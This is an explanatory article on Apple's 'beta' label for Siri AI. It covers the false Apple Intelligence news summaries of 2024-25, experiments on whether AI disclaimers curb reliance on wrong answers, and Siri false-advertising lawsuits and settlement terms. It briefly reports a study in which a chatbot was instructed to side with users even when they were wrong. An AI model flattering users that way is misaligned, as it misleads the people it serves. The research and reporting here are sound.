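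A better test would use a phone filled with an invented person's emails, photos and appointments, including traps such as last year's booking at the same hotel. Testers could write down the correct answers before asking anything, then count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They could ask each question several times to catch intermittent failures. If the true error rate were about 5%, about 460 different requests would be enough to measure it to within two percentage points.

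## Does the label protect users from wrong answers?

In January 2025, Apple answered complaints about false statements in its AI notification summaries by saying that its AI features were in beta. The summaries are part of Apple Intelligence and condense several alerts from an app into one short text on the lock screen. They appear without the user asking a question, but they resemble Siri AI's search for a hotel confirmation number because in both cases a language model reads text already on the phone and restates part of it.

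### The false news alerts

The summaries reached Britain in December 2024. That month, some iPhone owners saw an alert under the BBC's name with the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC complained to Apple. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* quotes a BBC spokesperson as saying that audiences must be able to trust anything published in the BBC's name, "and that includes notifications".

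The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* lists other errors. In November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts suggested that Israel's prime minister was under arrest. On January 3, 2025, one summary of BBC alerts declared Luke Littler the world darts champion hours before he won the title, and another claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

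Apple first responded to the BBC on January 6, saying that "Apple Intelligence features are in beta" and that user feedback was helping to improve them. It said the summaries were optional, encouraged people to report unexpected ones, and promised an update that would make it clearer when Apple's AI had written the text.

The planned update did not satisfy press groups. Reporters Without Borders said it "just transfers the responsibility to users", and Britain's National Union of Journalists wanted Apple to remove the feature. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, complained that Apple was using the news as "a kind of test product". He saw the testing itself as the problem, so calling the feature a beta did not answer his complaint.

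Ten days after its reply, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in the third test version of iOS 18.3. iClarified's *iOS 18.3 Beta 3 Disables Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries for Select Apps* (2025) found a "Temporarily Unavailable" notice on Apple's News and Sports apps and on YouTube, but not on X. Summaries for other apps continued, in italics to set them apart from ordinary alerts. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* describes a new way to turn summaries off from a notification.

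Apple also added warnings, including "Summaries may contain errors" on the settings page. People who turned the feature on saw a notice that it was a beta and might produce unexpected results, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes a more specific warning, "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", followed by advice to double-check important information.

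The "beta" label gave Apple an initial response to criticism but did not stop it. PhoneArena predicted 16 months later that Apple would use the same excuse for Siri. The new notice still used the word but also explained what could go wrong, which suggests that Apple no longer expected "beta" to be enough. The label had also been in the wrong place for readers, in the settings and the fine print, while the false headline was on the lock screen under the name of a news organization they trusted.

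People who use Siri AI can't count on similar help, because a traveler who gets the wrong confirmation number has no broadcaster to complain for them.

Reporters Without Borders wanted the summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No language model can meet that standard. In *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee this without human oversight. If some errors get through, it matters whether a warning helps people catch them.

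### Experiments with general warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on this question. It separates doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which studies often mix up. A hotel guest might doubt the number Siri gives but read it out anyway because people are waiting behind them. General warnings that an AI can be wrong are among the easiest measures for a company to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review.

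None of the experiments described here tested the word "beta". Two recent ones used the closest substitute, the warning that ChatGPT shows its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

In the first study, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) divided 603 Americans into six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw the disclaimer, and agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who had seen no warning. With roughly 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the data were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

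Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false. This lowered their trust in AI in general but did not significantly weaken the article's influence. In a second experiment with 620 people, a short correction that criticized the article's arguments did reduce its influence, but only someone who knows that an answer is wrong can correct it.

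Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received an argument for the other, presented as ChatGPT's advice. They changed their minds 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The students seldom followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning could not have lowered that rate much. The 95% confidence interval is also consistent with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the experiment tested how willing students were to take advice rather than whether they could spot a wrong answer.

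One study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), did find a benefit from reminding people to verify an AI model's advice. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the model's advice, then answered again. For some, the advice ended with the reminder. On the logic questions, the reminder cut the share of people who switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice from 56% to 44%, and people who saw it followed good advice at least as often as those who didn't.

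The reminder did not clearly improve people's judgment of the advice about the jars. The logic result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers made about a dozen such comparisons across the two tasks and three types of intervention, so it could be due to chance. The participants also had their own answer to compare with the AI's, unlike people who ask Siri for a number they have forgotten.

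*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that stayed on the screen in a much larger experiment. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they were still about as sure that they were in the right as people who saw no warning, and no more willing to apologize.

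Flattery may be harder to resist than a false fact because people want to believe it, and the researchers leave open whether warnings about hallucinations fail in the same way. The study is still relevant to Siri because "beta" is closer to the banner that only said what kind of product the chatbot was, which changed nothing. The banner that described a specific fault at least changed people's opinions of the chatbot.

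A warning might even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, reports that some took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and knew its limits. This is weak evidence from a small, exploratory study by a high school student. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, so it is unclear what the ratings measured. Still, Siri customers could plausibly take "beta" to mean that Apple is careful and watching for mistakes.

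The warnings in these experiments were generally more explicit than "beta", and people saw them alongside the AI's text. Siri AI users mostly see the label in Settings, perhaps months before they get a wrong answer, so the label is unlikely to work better than the warnings did. However, people have to choose to join the beta, which may help them remember that they are using one. The experiments were also single sessions, so they didn't test how people behave after months with an assistant that has access to their email.

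### Warnings about one answer, and links to sources

A warning can also mark the words or answers that are most likely to be wrong. Bo and colleagues tested this by highlighting words the model had given a low probability. Links to sources make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these links by giving 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta.

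| Experiment | What people saw | Went along with correct answers | Went along with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Advice with no warning | 66% | 56% |
| | Advice with a general reminder | 71% | 44% |
| | Advice with doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | A short answer | 67% | 78% |
| | A short answer with three links | 73% | 68% |

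The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the figures for the logic questions only count cases where people had first disagreed with the AI. The differences within each experiment are still informative. Highlighting helped people reject bad advice, but they also seem to have rejected more good advice, though that increase could be chance. They also rated the AI as less helpful. A word can have a low probability even when the statement is true, since the model may only be unsure how to phrase it.

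Links made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Even with links, though, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links.

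But links also made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, perhaps because sources make an answer look more trustworthy to people who don't read them.

An assistant can also express doubt in words, for example by saying "I think". This only helps if it uses such phrases more often when it is wrong. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that these phrases often don't match the model's internal confidence. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model's wording matched its confidence.

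The review also mentions an experiment in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where an AI tended to fail. If Apple's tests showed that Siri AI often confused old bookings with current ones, Apple could warn people about that mistake, so that a hotel guest would know to check the date.

### Why a permanent label does little

The beta label is the same for every answer, so it can't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose Siri answers 100 questions about someone's email and gets five wrong, and each answer takes 20 seconds to check. A user who takes the label seriously would spend about 33 minutes checking all 100 answers, or nearly seven minutes for each error found. If Siri instead marked ten answers as doubtful, including four of the five wrong ones, the user could check those ten in just over three minutes and miss only one error.

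Few people would spend the 33 minutes. Most of the answers they checked would be right, so they would learn that checking is a waste of time. Bo and colleagues raise a related problem called alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong. They suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best for new and occasional chatbot users. People may instead forget about a label in Settings, since most have no reason to go back to that page.

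The label is even less helpful when Siri replies by voice, because someone listening to an answer on a watch doesn't see a label in the iPhone's settings. It is unclear whether Siri AI ever gives a spoken warning. Hearing "this may be wrong" after every reply would quickly become tiresome, but a brief remark about a particular answer, such as "I found two bookings", could be useful.

Apple's advertising also works against the label. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organizations that warn people about their AI also promote it, and that the promotion can reduce the doubt the warning was meant to create. Someone who has heard that Siri is "profoundly more capable" may reasonably assume that it can copy a number out of an email.

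### What the label can do

The label is more useful before people start relying on Siri AI. It can lower their expectations, and a person who expects problems might keep a paper copy of a boarding pass or set an important alarm by hand. The experiment with the flattering chatbot offers some support for this, since the more explicit banners made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But those banners described a fault, so the word "beta" in Settings may have less effect.

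The label can also encourage people to report problems. Apple asked for such reports in 2025, and in the fall of 2026 a bug that podfeet reported was gone in the next Mac update. Reporting works well when a request fails but much less well when Siri gives a convincing false answer, because people can't report an error they haven't noticed. If Apple relied mainly on complaints, it would hear far more about slow timers than about wrong confirmation numbers.

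The option to return to Siri Classic has the same weakness. It helps users who are tired of waiting 20 seconds for a timer, but users who believe Siri's false answers have no reason to switch back.

### Safeguards against single errors

Siri AI already has some of the more specific protections, although the evidence for several of them is thin.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Does Siri AI have it? |
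|---|---|---|
| Naming or linking to the source | A wrong detail, if the user opens the source | Yes, in Cult of Mac's June test and podfeet's donation example |
| Asking before it acts | A message to the wrong person, or an event on the wrong day | Unclear how consistently |
| Marking doubtful answers | Errors the model can tell are likely | No sign of it in the reviews |
| Explaining typical mistakes | Errors of a familiar kind | Not in Apple's setup instructions or support page |
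| Leaving out tasks that fail too often | Every error in those tasks | Partly, since Apple has held back on long agent tasks |

Sources are the most useful of these for personal questions. The experiment by Kim and colleagues may underestimate how much sources help Siri users, because its participants had to read web pages about unfamiliar subjects, while a hotel guest only has to find a number in one short email. But the guest may be in a hurry, and participants often ignored the links even when their only task was to answer correctly.

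Confirmation is better suited to actions. If Siri shows a message and the recipient's name before sending it, the user can easily spot the wrong Anna because they know which one they meant. The same step would do little for the hotel guest. If Siri asked "Save 48213 as your confirmation number?", most people would say yes.

People who have to approve every timer will soon approve everything without reading it, so confirmation makes more sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message. Podfeet sometimes had to unlock the iPhone before Siri would create a reminder. That requirement can stop a stranger from using the phone, but it doesn't prevent a reminder from having the wrong date.

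## Does the label protect Apple from legal claims?

iPhone buyers have twice sued Apple in a California federal court for advertising a better Siri than they got. Apple won the case about the original Siri, which had a beta label, but the label was not the reason. In the other case, about features that Apple advertised in 2024 and then delayed, it has agreed to pay $250 million.

No court seems to have ruled on Siri AI's label yet, so its legal effect must be partly inferred from these two cases. There is no public evidence that Apple chose the label on legal advice.

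### The iPhone 4S case

Frank Fazio bought an iPhone 4S in November 2011 after watching two of Apple's Siri commercials. When he asked Siri which of two McDonald's sandwiches had more fat, it paused for a long time and then replied that it didn't understand. Another buyer, Daniel Balassone, tried to copy a commercial featuring a guitarist. He asked how to play an A chord, and Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart".

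In 2012, they and two other buyers sued Apple for false advertising, misrepresentation and breach of warranty. They argued that they had paid extra for an assistant that didn't work as shown. The iPhone 4S started at $199, about twice the price of the older iPhone 4.

Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge hears no evidence, but assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Apple argued, among other things, that it had told the public Siri was a beta. For this argument, Apple relied on a 1995 ruling about a sweepstakes mailing that put the conditions for winning right next to the exciting news, where no reasonable reader could ignore them.

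In July 2013, Judge Claudia Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that comparison. She pointed out that the commercials did not mention a beta. Apple's website sometimes had an orange "beta" label next to Siri's name, but the word was often at the bottom of the page in much smaller type. Wilken also declined to consider one of Apple's web pages about Siri because Apple had not shown that users would necessarily have seen it, according to a law blog post (Tushnet, 2013).

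Wilken wrote that Apple might still use its beta notices "as a defense on the facts", so the ruling did not find the label worthless. Apple could have argued later, with evidence, that buyers had seen the word "beta" and understood it, but the case ended before anyone had to decide that.

The case ended because the buyers' complaint was too vague. Wilken dismissed it in 2013 for failing to explain what Apple had promised and how Siri fell short, but let them file a new one. The new complaint alleged that the ads led them to expect Siri to work "on a consistent basis". At a hearing, Wilken had already asked them what that meant, and whether 90% or 50% would be good enough. They never gave a figure, and on February 14, 2014, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case for good.

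Wilken also found that Apple's descriptions of Siri as a "breakthrough" and "this amazing assistant" were puffery, the legal term for praise so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. If the buyers meant that Siri should be nearly perfect, she thought no reasonable person would expect that from a commercial, since people know that companies don't advertise failed attempts. Her final ruling mentions the beta only in the background facts.

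The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2016 by two votes to one, without mentioning the beta. Judge Silverman dissented, writing that the buyers had described exactly what the commercials showed Siri doing and what it did instead. He called Apple's point that it had never promised consistency "baloney", because no refrigerator commercial promises to keep food cold consistently either. He accepted that Apple might later prove that an occasional mistake was reasonable, but thought the buyers deserved the chance to continue. The court refused to rehear the case that May.

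The majority marked its decision as not precedent, so other judges do not have to follow it. A different court could find Silverman's refrigerator argument more persuasive.

### The case over the delayed features

Peter Landsheft sued Apple on March 19, 2025, the same month Apple delayed the new Siri. The court later combined his case with seven similar ones. The cases concerned Siri features Apple had previewed in June 2024. In one demonstration, a user asked Siri about their mother's flight (MacRumors, 2026). Apple advertised the features for several months before pulling the ads, according to Fortune (2026).

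The buyers' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) alleges that Apple showed the new Siri as fully working when it "did not yet exist", and that people paid more for their iPhones as a result. Apple denies wrongdoing. Its executives have insisted that the 2024 demonstration used real software, but even if it did, people who bought the phones could not use that software.

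Apple tried to have this case dismissed as well. One of its main arguments, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), was that the buyers had not shown they relied on any particular false statement. A similar argument had helped Apple in 2013. This time the judge seems never to have ruled on it, because the two sides reached a deal in principle five days after Apple filed its last brief.

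Press reports give different dates for the settlement because it happened in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 8, 2025 | Agreement in principle, during mediation |
| May 5, 2026 | Date of the full agreement, which the lawyers filed with the court |
| July 17, 2026 | Preliminary approval by the court |
| December 21, 2026 | Last day to claim, object or opt out |
| February 24, 2027 | Hearing on final approval |

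The Next Web dates the agreement to late 2025, while The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) uses the May date. Both dates are defensible. Fortune reported preliminary approval in May, before the court had given it. Judge Noël Wise first scheduled the final hearing for September 2027 and then moved it seven months earlier, as MacRumors (2026) reported in August.

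The court has not given the settlement final approval, and nobody has been paid. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Wise found the terms fair enough to put to the buyers but did not decide whether Apple had broken the law. She also overruled five of the named buyers, who wanted separate groups for people with stronger claims, because in her view the missing features were worth the same on every phone.

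### Who gets paid

The settlement covers U.S. residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, and did not buy it to resell. It includes about 37 million phones. Buyers must also confirm on the claim form that they expected a Siri feature from Apple Intelligence when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

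Payments start at $25 per phone, rising to as much as $95 if few people claim and falling if very many do. The lawyers' fees come out of the $250 million first, and Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple’s Misleading AI Claims* (2026) puts them at an estimated $70 million.

The payment will probably be well above $25 per phone. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, reported on December 7 that the buyers' lawyers expect at least $61.06 per phone, the full amount their experts think people overpaid. Lake also cites the newsletter TidBITS, which calculated that payments would fall to $25 only if about 7 million claims came in. By the same arithmetic, $61 corresponds to about 2.9 million claims, or 8% of the phones. If the owners of all 37 million phones claimed, they would get less than $5 per phone.

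The settlement will cost Apple much less than losing could have. An overpayment of $61.06 on each of 37 million phones would total nearly $2.3 billion, about nine times the settlement. That figure relies on the buyers' own experts, whom Apple would have challenged at trial. The buyers' lawyers also gave reasons to accept less, including "unsettled legal questions" about how to measure reliance and damages when a company sells an AI product.

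### An unreliable feature and a missing one

| | iPhone 4S case | Delayed features case |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' complaint | Siri often failed at things the ads showed | The advertised features never arrived on time |
| Beta label | On Siri, but not in the TV ads | On Apple Intelligence, but the features in dispute had not come out |
| Court's view of the complaint | Too vague | No ruling |
| Result | Dismissed in 2014, upheld in 2016 | $250 million, awaiting final approval |

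The iPhone 4S case failed over Wilken's question of how often Siri should work. That question would have been easy to answer in Landsheft's case, because the features weren't on the phone at all and the buyers did not need to argue about how often they should have worked. Apple could hardly dispute that the features were missing, since it had announced the delay itself.

A beta label gives Apple little protection against claims that it advertised a feature that wasn't there. People who read "beta" on an Apple Intelligence page would think the feature in the commercial might work badly, not that it was missing, so the label doesn't correct the false impression that the buyers complained about. Apple Intelligence had the label in the fall of 2024, and Apple still ended up paying.

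That explanation is an inference, because no judge compared the two cases or ruled on the later one, and other explanations are possible. Landsheft's side had expert surveys that put a price on the missing features, while the iPhone 4S buyers never got far enough in their case to use such surveys. Apple also had its own reasons to settle. In a statement quoted by Lake, it described the dispute as being about "the availability of two additional features" and said it wanted to stay focused on its work. A company can pay $250 million to avoid years of embarrassing testimony even if it expects to win.

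A finding from outside the courts supports the same conclusion. In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, an American industry body that reviews advertising, criticized an Apple web page that listed Apple Intelligence features, including the new Siri, under the words "Available Now." It concluded that readers would think all the features had been ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale. Apple had explained the timing in footnotes and small print, but the division found that these weren't clear enough or close enough to the claim, and recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had already released, but agreed to comply.

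The division's recommendations are not binding, and its decision was about dates rather than the word "beta". But like Wilken in 2013, it asked whether an ordinary person would see the qualification along with the claim. Apple's beta notices for Apple Intelligence were also in the fine print.

### A lawsuit about Siri AI itself

Suppose someone bought a new iPhone in the fall of 2026 because Apple had shown Siri AI finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email, but Siri AI keeps giving the buyer the wrong number. The delayed features case would be of limited use, since the buyer has Siri AI, and the complaint would look much more like Fazio's.

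"Profoundly more capable" would probably count as puffery, as "breakthrough" did. The hotel example is more promising for the buyer, because Wilken accepted that showing Siri perform a particular task could count as a specific claim about the product, even though the adjectives around it could not. But the buyer would then have to say how often Siri AI should find the right number and how often it does. No one has independently measured its error rate, and for now that may protect Apple more than the label does.

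The label could still help. False advertising claims in California usually depend on whether a reasonable consumer would be misled, and Apple could argue that a reasonable consumer expects mistakes from a beta. How well this argument worked would depend on when the buyer saw the label. Most people see it in Settings after they have paid for the phone, too late to affect what they were willing to pay. If a commercial showed Siri AI's best features without mentioning the beta, Apple would have the same difficulty as in 2013.

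The buyer could also dispute the meaning of "beta". In 2011, Apple said the label meant the company would add more languages and services. A company that uses the word that way can't easily claim later that it was a warning about false answers. Apple hasn't defined the label for Siri AI, so each side could argue for its own interpretation.

Someone who got Siri AI through a free update to a phone they already owned would have a weaker claim than a new buyer. They paid nothing extra, so they can't say that Apple's advertising made them overpay. In the iPhone 4S case, Apple argued that one of California's consumer laws did not apply because it covers goods and services, and Siri was software. Wilken disagreed, because the buyers were complaining about the phone they had bought, which had Siri as its main new feature. That reasoning would not apply to someone who bought their phone years before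 Siri AI came out.

### License terms

Apple's iOS license limits its promises whether or not a feature is labeled "beta". Under the license, Apple has for years provided the software "as is" and "as available", to the extent the law allows. Those terms cover both finished and unfinished features, so a user who switches from Siri AI to Siri Classic gains no warranty. The label mostly supports the terms by making it harder for users to claim they didn't expect problems.

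"As is" is mainly meant to remove implied warranties, which are promises that the law automatically adds to a sale. The most important one is that goods are fit for their ordinary use. In the iPhone 4S case, Apple relied on its license and hardware warranty to remove these promises. The buyers answered that they could not have agreed to terms they had not seen. Older California decisions supported them to some extent, holding that a disclaimer handed over after the sale comes too late. Other judges in the same district had accepted terms inside the box if the customer could read them and return the product. Judge Wilken did not have to choose between these approaches, because she had no evidence about Apple's return policy that she could properly consider.

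She dismissed the implied warranty claim for a different reason. An iPhone's ordinary purpose is to be a smartphone, and the buyers' phones could still make calls and send messages. Even if using Siri was part of that purpose, the buyers admitted in their complaint that Siri could handle simple requests such as finding a gas station. The law requires only a minimum level of quality. Siri AI would probably meet that standard too, with or without a beta label.

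California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which buyers invoked in both cases, voids any waiver of its protections. If Apple misled people in an advertisement, it can't escape that law by having them tap "Agree" on a license or join a beta. It could only argue that the label, if people saw it in time, kept the advertisement from misleading them.

The European Union sets a firmer limit for some kinds of harm. Its new product liability directive, which expressly includes software, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Companies can't exclude liability under it by contract. People can claim for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property other than the defective product, and for the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. The directive does not cover purely financial losses. If a defect in Siri AI on a Mac in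 France destroyed someone's family photos, the owner might have a claim, but a traveler who paid for a second hotel room because of a wrong confirmation number would not.
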